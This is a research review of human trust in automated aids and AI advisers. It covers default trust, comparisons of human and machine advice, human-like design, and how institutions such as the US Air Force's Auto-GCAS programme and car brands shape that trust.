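If trust closely followed the evidence, people would gain trust in an improving aid as steadily as they lost it in a worsening one. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested this with 98 people, who played geologists checking the acidity of soil. In each of 300 trials, participants glimpsed a pattern of blue and orange squares and decided which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated system recommended an answer. Its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 50 for one group, dropping ten points every 50 trials, and rose from 50 per cent to 100 for the other.

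Trust started high and then declined among people whose aid was getting worse. But it also declined among people whose aid was getting better, and it stayed low even in the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was right. With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so these people may have decided early on that it was useless and stopped paying attention.

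However, their own accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they must have been following at least some of its advice even though their trust ratings didn't rise. A supervisor who watched only their decisions would have thought they were coming to trust the aid.

In a second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and became perfect by the fourth block of 50 trials. Their trust rose until the aid reached 100 per cent and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that an aid should be reasonably reliable before people start using it, even if it will improve later.

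However, during the first 50 trials, people with the 70 per cent aid trusted it less than the other group trusted the 50 per cent aid, so early ratings can't have depended on accuracy alone. The participants received no feedback on their answers and could judge the aid only by comparing its advice with a picture they had seen for 1.2 seconds. Their first ratings may well have reflected what they expected of such a system, plus some chance differences between the groups.

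Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the experiment with 80 people recruited online, but told them the right answer after every trial. Trust stayed roughly level in both groups for all 300 trials, whereas in the earlier experiment it had fallen in the group whose aid improved. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even after it had become no better than chance.

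This is surprising because Yang and colleagues found that participants adjusted their trust after every answer. The difference may be partly due to how often the researchers asked for trust ratings. Yang and colleagues asked after every trial, which would keep the aid's latest success or failure in participants' minds, while Holland and Neyedli asked after every tenth. Operators at work are seldom asked to rate their trust, so the slower pattern may be more typical of them.

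Stable trust of this kind is learned, though it is easy to mistake for default trust because operators may later behave as though they had made up their minds in advance. Both groups in Holland and Neyedli's experiment had read about the same kind of system, and the lasting difference between them came from whether their first trials with the aid went well.

### Chatbot users who always check or never do

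In experiments with simple aids, researchers usually decide how much evidence people receive, but chatbot users can often look up the answer to their question. In the 2026 experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether participants looked up the answers depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model from 2025, and the six questions were obscure, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people.

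Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to check its answers.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more agreed with it more often, so they got more answers right when it was right and more wrong when it was wrong. Since the chatbot was right exactly half the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out. With an aid that was nearly always right, people who trusted it by default would have done well, and those who habitually checked its answers would have wasted a lot of time.

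Afterwards, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to believe the chatbot. Nineteen described trusting chatbots by default and 31 described distrusting them by default, while most didn't mention trust. Default distrust therefore seems at least as common as default trust among people who notice that they have a default. Someone who has never doubted a chatbot would probably not think to mention trusting it.

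One of the trusting participants wrote that using ChatGPT all day had led to "kind of blindly" trusting it. The participant had never used the experiment's chatbot before, so this was default trust, but it came from long experience with a similar chatbot. People who used chatbots more often also tended to trust them more. For many users, then, default trust in a new chatbot is partly a habit carried over from older ones, which may have made mistakes that they never noticed.

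The experiment is a weak test of prior trust because it measured trust late and because many people dropped out when the researchers asked them to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see whether they checked, which may have encouraged some of them to check.

The researchers also gave half the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one that used emojis and greeted each question with "Amazing question!" Warmth did not affect whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress this result because agreeing with a wrong answer does harm. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, where it narrowly missed statistical significance, so the data don't show that warmth matters more for wrong answers. A friendly manner seems to make people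 somewhat more willing to go along with a chatbot in general, whatever they thought of chatbots beforehand.

### How long default trust lasts

Default trust fades fastest when the operator quickly finds out whether the aid was right. Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment found out within seconds, and most finished all 40 tests in about nine minutes. By then, the aid's record had clearly affected trust, which was 82 out of 100 among people with the 90 per cent aid and 57 among people with the 70 per cent aid.

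Nine minutes of immediate feedback reduced the influence of participants' initial attitudes but did not remove it. Before the experiment, participants had answered a questionnaire about their tendency to trust machines in general. Among people whose aids were equally reliable, trust after the fortieth test was about 4.5 points higher for each extra ten points on that questionnaire. Trust was about 13 points higher for each extra ten points of reliability.

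Default trust can last much longer without feedback, as in the Beta example. Participants in the chatbot experiment were no more likely to visit ordinary websites for the sixth question than for the first. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease may not discover a mistake until she moves out, or may never discover it.

Default trust can end abruptly when an operator notices errors, as it did for the students looking for soldiers, unless she expected some. An operator who has heard that an aid is imperfect has less trust to lose. A good explanation of the aid's imperfections can therefore make default trust last longer, which is helpful if the aid is accurate and harmful if it isn't.

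The clearest signs of default trust come from people who are new to a task and find it hard. Students searching for camouflaged soldiers thought highly of the aid before they saw it fail, and students who struggled with the pasteuriser switched the pump to automatic control almost at once. Neither group had the skill to do much better alone, whereas an expert has less need to take an aid's advice.

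Far less is known about professionals. Lee notes that when Balfe and colleagues studied railway staff who used automation in their everyday work, predictability was one of the things that mattered for trust. This suggests that experienced operators rely on how they have seen the system perform. But these staff had been using the system for some time, so the study can't show what they thought of it at first. New screeners and signallers have also been trained and have heard colleagues' stories about the equipment, so they may have a firm opinion of the aid, and good reasons for it, before they first use it.

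## Whether the same advice is trusted differently from a person and from a machine

A new screener's trust in an aid may depend partly on what her trainer calls it. Suppose the trainer tells one group of screeners that a computer draws the red outlines, and another group that an experienced colleague draws them in a back room. If both groups see the same outlines on the same bags, any difference in their trust must come from what they believe about the source.

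Researchers keep the advice the same because people and machines normally make different mistakes. A tired colleague might miss a knife that any aid would find, while an aid might flag a hairdryer that no colleague would suspect. An operator who trusted them differently at work might only be responding to their track records. When the advice is the same, researchers can test whether people apply social rules to machines or have separate expectations of them.

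However, the labels "computer" and "colleague" also suggest how accurate the advice will be, which affects how far trust falls after an error. In the Beta model, an operator who expects an accuracy of *m*, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen *n* answers, lowers her estimate by *m*/(*n* + 1) after one wrong answer. With *n* = 10, someone who expects 90 per cent accuracy from a machine lowers her estimate by 8.2 percentage points, while someone who expects 60 per cent from a colleague lowers hers by 5.5. A machine could therefore lose more trust than a person after the same mistake simply because people had expected more of it.

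### Experts and novices in luggage screening

In an experiment Madhavan and Wiegmann published in 2007, participants completed 200 trials of a simulated luggage-screening task with help from an adviser. The researchers described the adviser as either a person or an automated aid, and as either a novice or an expert, a difference they called *pedigree*. The adviser was right 70 per cent of the time for some participants and 90 per cent for others.

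In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), participants trusted expert advisers more than novices. When the automated aid was right 90 per cent of the time, they also thought the "expert" aid was more reliable than the equally accurate "novice" one. When it was right 70 per cent of the time, they followed the expert aid more at first, but by the end they followed the novice aid more and thought it was more reliable.

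An adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time makes about 60 mistakes in 200 trials, which is a lot for an expert. The simple Beta model can't explain why the expert aid ended up behind, just as it can't explain the similar reversal that Merritt and Ilgen found. Participants may have marked the aid down for falling short of its description, or they may have stopped believing the description.

In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, the dissertation behind the article, Madhavan (2005) reports that participants depended more on a novice aid than on a novice person. After errors, however, they followed expert aids much less than they followed expert people. Both results fit the perfect automation schema.

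The expert aid lost much of its influence on participants' decisions after it made errors, but their trust ratings did not fall in the same way. Participants always reported more trust in automation than in people. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that people simply prefer machines.

Spain also ran an experiment in which 115 people searched radar images for military targets with an aid described as an expert or a novice. Those told the aid was an expert raised more false alarms. The descriptions and the aid's stated confidence had the most influence when the images were poor, so a label may matter most to operators who can't easily check the advice.

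### Which human?

More recent experiments have often found that people trust a human adviser more than a machine. In three experiments, Rieger and colleagues (2022) gave more than 800 people advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Participants decided on loans in the first experiment, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans in the second, and judged how reactive the containers in a chemical plant were in the third. Half the participants saw their adviser make an obvious mistake. The table shows average trust ratings out of 100.

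| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-ray scans | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | 79 | 67 | 67 |

People trusted the human more than the machines in all three tasks, and their trust in the machines did not fall more after a mistake than their trust in the human did. The researchers had expected people to trust machines more at first and to forgive them less. Participants also did not seem to expect near-perfect performance. In the X-ray task, they estimated their adviser's reliability at 77 per cent on average, although every adviser was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

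In the loan task, participants trusted the human more without thinking the human was more reliable, so their extra trust must have come from something besides expected accuracy. It may have come from responsibility, which they attributed to the human far more than to either machine. This would fit the philosophers' idea that trust involves expecting someone to stand by a commitment, since a loan officer can answer for a bad recommendation in a way that software can't.

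The preference was different when participants imagined being judged. In the loan task, they were more willing to be assessed by an AI or a decision support system than by a human. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people want an assessment free of personal bias and see machines as more objective. If so, being human can both help and hurt an adviser, because people are capable of both good will and prejudice.

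Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), ran an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays. Each participant had an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser was perfect at first, then made mistakes, and then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and their judgments of reliability followed the same order. Trust fell when the adviser made mistakes and recovered when the mistakes stopped, and participants were equally forgiving of all three.

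In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase to mean that people trust AI less than human experts throughout, but that their trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way. They chose the name to contrast with the perfect automation schema, which predicts higher initial trust in machines and a steeper fall after a failure. The name could mislead, though, because participants still trusted the AI more than a human novice. Whether people seemed to prefer humans or machines therefore depended on whether the AI was compared with the expert or the novice.

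A study of trust in "humans" therefore has to specify which humans. In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* (Sharan and Romano, 2020), 171 adults played a game in which they guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. Some received suggestions supposedly from an AI, others received suggestions supposedly from earlier players, and a control group received none. The suggestions were random, but people followed the AI's more often and reported believing them more. Earlier players have no special insight into a hidden card, so this result is consistent with the low ranking of novices in the X-ray experiment.

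Expertise doesn't explain every difference, because participants in Madhavan's experiment reported more trust in automation even when the human was described as an expert. *Who's the real expert here?* modelled its descriptions of advisers on Madhavan and Wiegmann's but found a bias toward the human. Its participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs, and preferred the human's advice unless the machine had far greater expertise. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) gave 126 people conflicting advice from a human and a machine, and found that trust in the human rose with perceived risk.

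The convoy task differed from luggage screening in at least two ways that might matter. It involved danger to soldiers' lives, so participants may have wanted somebody to be responsible for the advice. They also had both advisers at once, which may have made them think more about the difference between a person and a machine than if they had met only one.

### Does a human-like machine keep trust better?

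If people apply social rules to machines, making a machine more human-like should bring people's trust in it closer to their trust in a person. De Visser and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain.

The researchers call this *trust resilience*. Because the advice was getting worse, the participants whose trust held up best were adjusting least to the adviser's performance. Resilience would help an operator whose aid recovered from a brief fault, because she would keep using it. If the aid kept deteriorating, she would be better off with less resilient trust.

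When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, most of the difference between them disappeared. This suggests that a machine's behavior after an error can matter more than whether it looks like a person. The result supports the social theory only if the repair gave participants no new information about the quality of the advice.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (2024) reports an attempt to replicate the finding. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an adviser's answer, rated their trust and made a final choice. The advisers' accuracy started at 100 per cent and fell to 67.5, then 50 and finally zero. The decline in trust varied by adviser, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

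This replication is a weak test because every participant worked with all four advisers. After seeing the first go from perfect to useless, they had good reason to expect the same of the next. Each adviser also had only six words at each level of accuracy, if the words were divided evenly, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the failure to replicate makes the original finding less certain.

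A machine's behaviour may affect trust more than its appearance does. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from robots. The advice was random, and the robots had introduced themselves as fallible, but participants often changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. In the second experiment, robots that interacted in a human-like way gained somewhat more trust, largely regardless of how human they looked. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) makes a similar distinction in its title.

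Researchers can change how mechanical a system seems just by changing what they call it. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (2023) reports a study in which researchers described an investment adviser to about 650 people as either an "AI" or an "algorithm". People thought the algorithm was more mechanical and repetitive. After the adviser made a mistake, average trust was 67 for the AI and 63 for the algorithm, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for trust before the mistake.

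The social theory could explain this if "AI" sounds more like a person. But "AI" also suggests a system that can learn, and it makes sense to be more forgiving of an adviser that may not repeat its mistake. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the algorithm updates itself after every error and others that the AI never changes.

### Less trust but just as much influence

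People can trust a machine less than a person and still be just as influenced by its advice. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, tested this with two difficult legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Some participants had a "legal advisor" and others had an "AI legal advisor". Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read the advisor's argument for or against it, and rated their support again.

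In the first study, with 196 people, arguments for parole raised support by 5.1 points and arguments against it lowered support by 8.9. In the insanity case, the changes were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The AI and the human did not differ significantly in persuasiveness in either case, but participants approved less of the AI. In the insanity case, its average approval was 49, compared with 59 for the human. The gap in the parole case was similar (54 and 62) but narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' approval of an adviser was unrelated to how far they changed their minds.

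In the second study, 211 people each received opposing arguments about one case from a human and an AI. This made it easy to favour the human's side, but the two advisers were again about equally persuasive. This time the researchers also asked about trust, separating performance trust from moral trust, which includes sincerity.

| Average rating | Human adviser | AI adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
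| Performance trust | 3.47 | 3.14 | 0.33 |
| Moral trust | 3.48 | 2.54 | 0.94 |

The gap in moral trust was nearly three times as large as the gap in performance trust. Participants may have thought the AI was insincere, or they may have rated it low because sincerity did not seem to apply to a machine. Only the first explanation would mean that they judged the AI as they would judge a person.

Aydin and Malle explain the difference between persuasion and trust by suggesting that people assess an argument and its source separately. The reasons in a parole argument are equally good whoever presents them, but a red outline comes without reasons, so a screener has to rely more on what she thinks of its source. That might be why the label did affect how often people followed suggestions in the card game.

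But in Rieger and colleagues' loan experiment, participants followed the human and the machines equally closely even though they trusted the human more. Perhaps they found the decisions too hard to make alone and welcomed any help. The changes of opinion in the legal studies were also modest, so a small difference between the advisers could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the data from the parole case favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one in the first study and six to one in the second.

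Reported trust can also fail to match behaviour when the only advice comes from a machine. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) studied certified airport screeners and found no link between how much they reported trusting an aid and how often they followed it. The gap that Aydin and Malle found may therefore have as much to do with trust ratings in general as with AI.

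### Between friends and strangers

Researchers can also ask people how much they trust AI compared with people they know, without presenting any advice. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) surveyed 289 people in China and 288 in the United States for *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* Participants rated the trustworthiness of six kinds of people, embodied AI (which has a physical form) and disembodied AI (such as a chatbot), all on the same five-point scale.

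| Average trust | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Participants in both countries trusted AI less than close friends and family but much more than strangers. Compared with ordinary friends, Chinese participants trusted both embodied and disembodied AI more, while Americans trusted embodied AI slightly more and disembodied AI about the same. Average trust in people was similar in the two countries, but trust in AI was about 0.6 points higher in China, so the difference doesn't seem to come from Chinese participants giving higher ratings in general.

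People who trusted other people more also tended to trust AI more, but the correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.31. Trust in any one group of people accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in trust in AI. This suggests that trust in people and trust in AI are related, but much less closely than one would expect if people simply extended their trust in people to machines.

Participants trusted embodied AI more than disembodied AI by about the same margin in China (0.18 points) and the United States (0.20 points). Zhang and colleagues had predicted that a physical body would increase trust more in China, because people in East Asia may be readier to see robots as social partners.

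The researchers did find that the factors associated with trust differed by country and type of AI. In China, a general willingness to trust people helped to explain the link between having been deceived and trusting embodied AI less, much as it did for trust in people. This pattern did not appear for disembodied AI in China, or for either kind of AI in the United States. The researchers conclude that Chinese participants probably judged embodied AI somewhat like a person, while Americans saw AI mainly as a tool.

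The American half of this conclusion is doubtful because answers to the four questions about willingness to trust were only weakly related in the American sample. Their internal consistency was 0.26, compared with 0.72 in China, where 1 would be perfect. A scale this inconsistent would probably miss a real connection. For about half the Chinese sample, the researchers could also control for how often people used AI. Several of the Chinese patterns then disappeared, though the smaller sample may partly explain this.

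It is also unclear what participants had in mind. The examples of embodied AI included smart speakers, robot vacuum cleaners and military robots, while the examples of disembodied AI included Tmall Genie, which is itself a smart speaker. Participants answered only one question about each kind of AI, though a longer questionnaire about AI in general gave a similar ranking.

More importantly, the survey did not specify what participants would be trusting anyone to do. A woman may trust her brother far more than a satnav and still follow the satnav when they disagree about the route. Her trust in him may rest on loyalty and affection, which have little to do with knowing the way. The survey therefore shows where people place AI among their relationships, but not whose advice they would take.

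### How the two theories score

The table compares the two theories on the points where they make different predictions.

| Point of disagreement | Evidence | Which theory does better |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Rieger and colleagues found that AI ranked between a human expert and a human novice | Neither |
| Fall after an error | Equal for humans and AI in the same experiment, but steeper for "expert" aids than for "expert" people in Madhavan's | The social theory, on the newer evidence |
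| Recovery | Equal for humans and AI when the advice became perfect again | Undecided |
| Human-like manner | Helped in de Visser and colleagues' experiments, with little sign of resilience in the replication | The social theory, narrowly |

Neither theory predicts initial trust well. The newer experiments count against the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. But people also trusted the AI less than the human expert, which they shouldn't have done if they treated it like a stranger in the same job. A simpler explanation is that people estimate how good each adviser is likely to be, and expect an AI to be better than a beginner but worse than a specialist.

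How trust recovers is still an open question because the X-ray experiment did not vary whether the adviser seemed well-meaning, which should help recovery according to the social theory. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people thought a customer-service chatbot was more honest, and forgave it more readily, when it was made more human-like.

Other evidence suggests that people have different expectations of humans and machines. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) describes two studies in which patients thought a person could learn from mistakes more than an AI could. In another study, patients trusted doctors much more than AI even when they knew that a human was more likely to make a biased error. Patients who hear about a mistake have to guess whether it will happen again, whereas participants in the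 X-ray experiment could see that the advice had improved. Beliefs about learning may therefore matter more when people get little evidence after a mistake.

Equal forgiveness of human and AI errors also supports the social theory less than it seems to. If operators merely revised a single estimate of accuracy as they saw right and wrong answers, they would lose similar amounts of trust after the same mistake by a human or an AI, as long as they had started with similar expectations of both.

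The X-ray experiments did not test the social theory's more distinctive prediction, which is about errors that look dishonest. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same wrong advice to have a biopsy and telling only some of them that the adviser's clinic earns money from every biopsy. The social theory would gain support if the people who were told this lost more trust than the others, both in a human doctor and in an AI, provided that they blamed the AI itself and not the clinic.

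## Whether the institution behind an aid changes operators' trust

Someone who distrusts a clinic may also distrust its AI, while a respected institution might lead people to trust an aid they would otherwise question. The cleanest test would give operators the same aid and change only who made, approved or bought it. Some of the richest evidence about working operators is less direct and comes from US fighter pilots, whom researchers surveyed and interviewed about a single system over several years.

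### A system that takes the controls

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, protects pilots who have passed out, become disoriented or failed to notice that they are about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, after about thirty years of development.

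Auto-GCAS therefore does more than a decision aid. A baggage screener can consider each red outline before she acts, but a pilot makes the main decision in advance by leaving the system on or switching it off. Leaving it on lets software take control close to the ground, so pilots may want more evidence than they would for an aid they can ignore.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* why earlier systems, which only gave warnings, weren't enough. In test flights, pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they felt they had to. The tests showed that a recovery would not seem premature if it began at most 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. But a pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning, so any warning early enough to help would seem premature, and pilots tended to switch such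 warnings off.

Many pilots also disliked the automatic version. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides by military researchers on the website of ASASI, an Australian society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalls in Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots did not really like it at first.

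### What fifteen test pilots credited

Before the Air Force introduced the system, researchers questioned 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. Two papers on these pilots emphasise different reasons for their trust.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) mostly describes the system itself. Pilots trusted it mainly because it did not take over needlessly. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its manoeuvre was the one they had learned to make themselves. They could see a recovery coming because two arrows on the display moved toward each other as it approached.

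In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, pilots said that their high opinion of the teams developing Auto-GCAS had increased their trust in it before they ever flew with it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer. Hearsay could also reduce trust. The researchers heard gossip that the system didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed, and some pilots thought they had flown with it when they had used a different system.

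The pilots' respect for the developers is good evidence that people can trust a system partly because of who developed it. But it is weaker evidence for impersonal trust, because the test pilots knew the engineers and managers and said they could have honest conversations with them.

Respect for the developers did not make the pilots trust the system fully. Eleven of them marked their first and current levels of trust on a graph that compared trust with the system's capability. They tended to start with too little trust and rise to slightly below the level its capability warranted. They described scepticism about new equipment as part of their training.

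The pilots described their first impressions after working with Auto-GCAS for a median of two and a half years, when they already knew how well it had turned out. They had also helped to test it, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made them too positive.

### How an organisation can earn trust without being its object

Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 Auto-GCAS engineers and interviewed 12 of them. The engineers withheld trust in the system until they had test data, partly because they felt responsible for the test pilots' lives. They said their first impressions of the system had little effect on how much they eventually trusted it.

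The engineers also understood what pilots wanted. On a ten-point scale of automation, 80 per cent of the engineers said they would be comfortable with level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. They most commonly guessed that pilots would choose level seven too, and about two thirds of the pilots did.

Niedober and colleagues argue that this mutual understanding helped the engineers design a system that pilots would accept. The 1.5-second limit came from asking pilots to fly toward the ground and say how anxious they felt. The designers also ranked avoiding collisions last of their three principles, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

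An organisation can therefore increase trust in an aid simply by improving it. A pilot who has never heard of the 1.5-second limit still benefits from it every time the system does not interfere with his flying. If he trusts the system because it never interferes, the organisation has caused his trust but is not what he trusts. For the institutional view to hold, his opinion of the organisation must affect his trust even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

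### From test pilots to ordinary pilots

Researchers then followed F-16 pilots who used Auto-GCAS in their normal work. *Trust in Automation Research* (Lyons, 2017) reports the first two surveys, in which pilots rated their trust and several related beliefs on seven-point scales. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each belief was related to trust when the others were held constant.

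| Belief | First survey (142 pilots) | Second survey (100 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, such as "Auto-GCAS is reliable" | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Benefits to the pilot personally | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Automation in general rarely makes mistakes | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Transparency (the pilot understands how it works) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Benevolence, such as "designed to help me" | 0.06 | −0.05 |

Performance was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in both surveys, benefits only in the first, and the other three beliefs in neither. Together, the five beliefs explained 47 per cent of the variance in trust in the first survey and 39 per cent in the second. On its own, benevolence correlated with trust (0.43 in the first survey, 0.24 in the second), but it added almost nothing to what the other beliefs explained.

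The comparison that seems to clearly favor performance over good intentions is not quite fair. One statement used to measure trust was that the pilot could count on the system to work when needed, which is close to calling it reliable. Pilots in the interviews rated benevolence extremely highly, and Lyons suspects that its scores in the second survey were too near the top of the scale to vary much. A belief that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people trust a system more than others do, even if all of them would stop trusting it without that belief.

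The survey shows that performance mattered to pilots' trust, but it could not have shown whether the institution behind the system did too. Every pilot surveyed flew for the same air force, with a system from the same developers, and none of the scales that Lyons lists measured what pilots thought of those developers or of the people who tested the system. When pilots could speak freely in interviews, they gave the reputation of the Air Force's test community as one of the main reasons for their trust.

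### A record that most pilots knew second-hand

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three rounds of the study, which ran from 2015 to 2018.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced a recovery by the system | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Moderate at best, and highly variable | Moderate to high | Very high |
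| What pilots knew about it | Little, with much confusion | More, especially stories of lives saved | The system was part of their training |

At first, about nine pilots in ten had never experienced an automatic recovery, so their ratings of the system's reliability were mostly based on what they had read, heard or seen on a screen. In the third round, when trust was very high, about two thirds still had not experienced one.

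Stories of pilots whom the system had saved did much to build trust. Lyons describes one case, the rescue of a student pilot that was captured on video, as the tipping point. The video became almost legendary. It was evidence about performance, but pilots got it from other people, so it doesn't fit the usual division between performance and reputation. Pilots can believe that a system is reliable because an organisation they trust showed them a recording.

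A recording of this kind shows that the system can save a life, but not how often it fails or takes over for no reason. Pilots who gave the video a lot of weight were trusting the Air Force to have told them about the failures too. Lyons recommends that organisations share failures as well as successes, which would make that trust more reasonable.

The pilots also had first-hand evidence, since they flew every day without a needless recovery and could start the same manoeuvre themselves with a related function. The number of respondents fell by almost half as trust rose, so part of the rise may reflect who remained in the study. Nobody compared these pilots with others who had the same system but heard no stories about it.

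Research on office technology suggests the same. Lyons and colleagues cite *Why do we trust new technology?* (Li, Hess and Valacich, 2008), a study of initial trust in organisational information systems, as finding that social beliefs and institutional norms predict early trust, as do beliefs about performance. This could happen in at least two ways. An employee may reason that her colleagues wouldn't use a bad system, or she may find it awkward to be the only one who refuses. She expects the system to work better only in the first case.

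### The name on the car

Car brands make it easier to vary the institution. For *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving systems* (2023), Cui, Tu and Itoh surveyed 206 Japanese drivers online in June 2020. The drivers read a description of a car that could drive itself on any road without supervision. They then imagined that each of nine brands sold such a car, and rated their trust in the brand and in its driving system from 1 to 7.

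Drivers who trusted a brand more also trusted its system more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65 (0.70 for men and 0.60 for women). Average trust in the system varied between brands even though the system was described the same way each time. After setting aside differences between drivers in how highly they rated everything, the brand accounted for about a tenth of the variance in trust in the system (partial eta squared of 0.10) and about a fifth of the variance in trust in the brand itself.

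The most trusted brand scored 4.75 and its system 3.91, while the least trusted brand scored 3.15 and its system 3.08. The brands differed by 1.60 points and their systems by 0.83, so about half of the difference in trust between the companies seems to have carried over to products people had never seen.

The coefficient of 0.65 is probably larger than the true effect. Each driver rated a brand and then immediately rated its system, nine times in a row, which encourages consistent answers. Drivers who tend to rate generously would also rate both highly. The difference between brands is better evidence, because the same people rated all nine. But a brand represents a company's products as well as the institution behind them, so drivers may reasonably expect a company that makes reliable engines to make reliable software, whatever they think of its honesty.

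A second survey hints that a brand's perceived honesty may affect trust. Another 103 drivers wrote down words they associated with five of the brands. One brand was about as familiar as the two most trusted ones, but its trust scores were clearly lower. Almost a quarter of the words people gave for it concerned recent unethical events, while the other four brands had no negative associations. One brand isn't enough to establish that scandal caused the difference, but the pattern fits the institutional view.

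Participants in both surveys answered without driving a car. Cui and colleagues measured what potential customers expected of an imaginary car, so their results describe trust before experience. They also cite an earlier study of automated driving that found no effect of brand reputation on trust, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What the public thinks of institutions that use AI

In studies of the general public, researchers have also varied which institution uses a technology. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, collected 18,758 answers from American adults between July 2020 and April 2021. Each question asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people trusted those in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. Some versions added that the institution used AI or another tool, and each version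 went to a different random sample.

| Institution | No tool mentioned | Uses AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

AI reduced trust in three of the institutions and slightly increased it in government agencies, which people trusted least to begin with. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust AI more than they trust the government.

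The results are consistent with people averaging their opinion of the institution and their opinion of AI. Without AI, the most and least trusted institutions were 1.48 points apart. With AI, the gap was 0.78, about half as large. If people did average the two, a trusted hospital's reputation would raise trust in its AI, but using the AI would also lower trust in the hospital.

However, companies lost slightly more trust for training workers on implicit bias (0.46 points) than for using AI (0.42), so part of the effect may come from mentioning anything new or controversial. More importantly, the question was about trust in an institution's leaders, not in its AI. Someone might distrust a police chief for buying facial recognition precisely because they expect it to work well. The experiment shows that opinions of institutions and of their technology are connected, but it doesn't show how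 much a police officer would trust the software.

### Job applicants and the managers who hire them

In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that trust in AI is partly trust in institutions. Job applicants are assessed by a hiring algorithm rather than using it. They can't inspect the data behind it, so they judge it by their opinion of the organisation that uses it.

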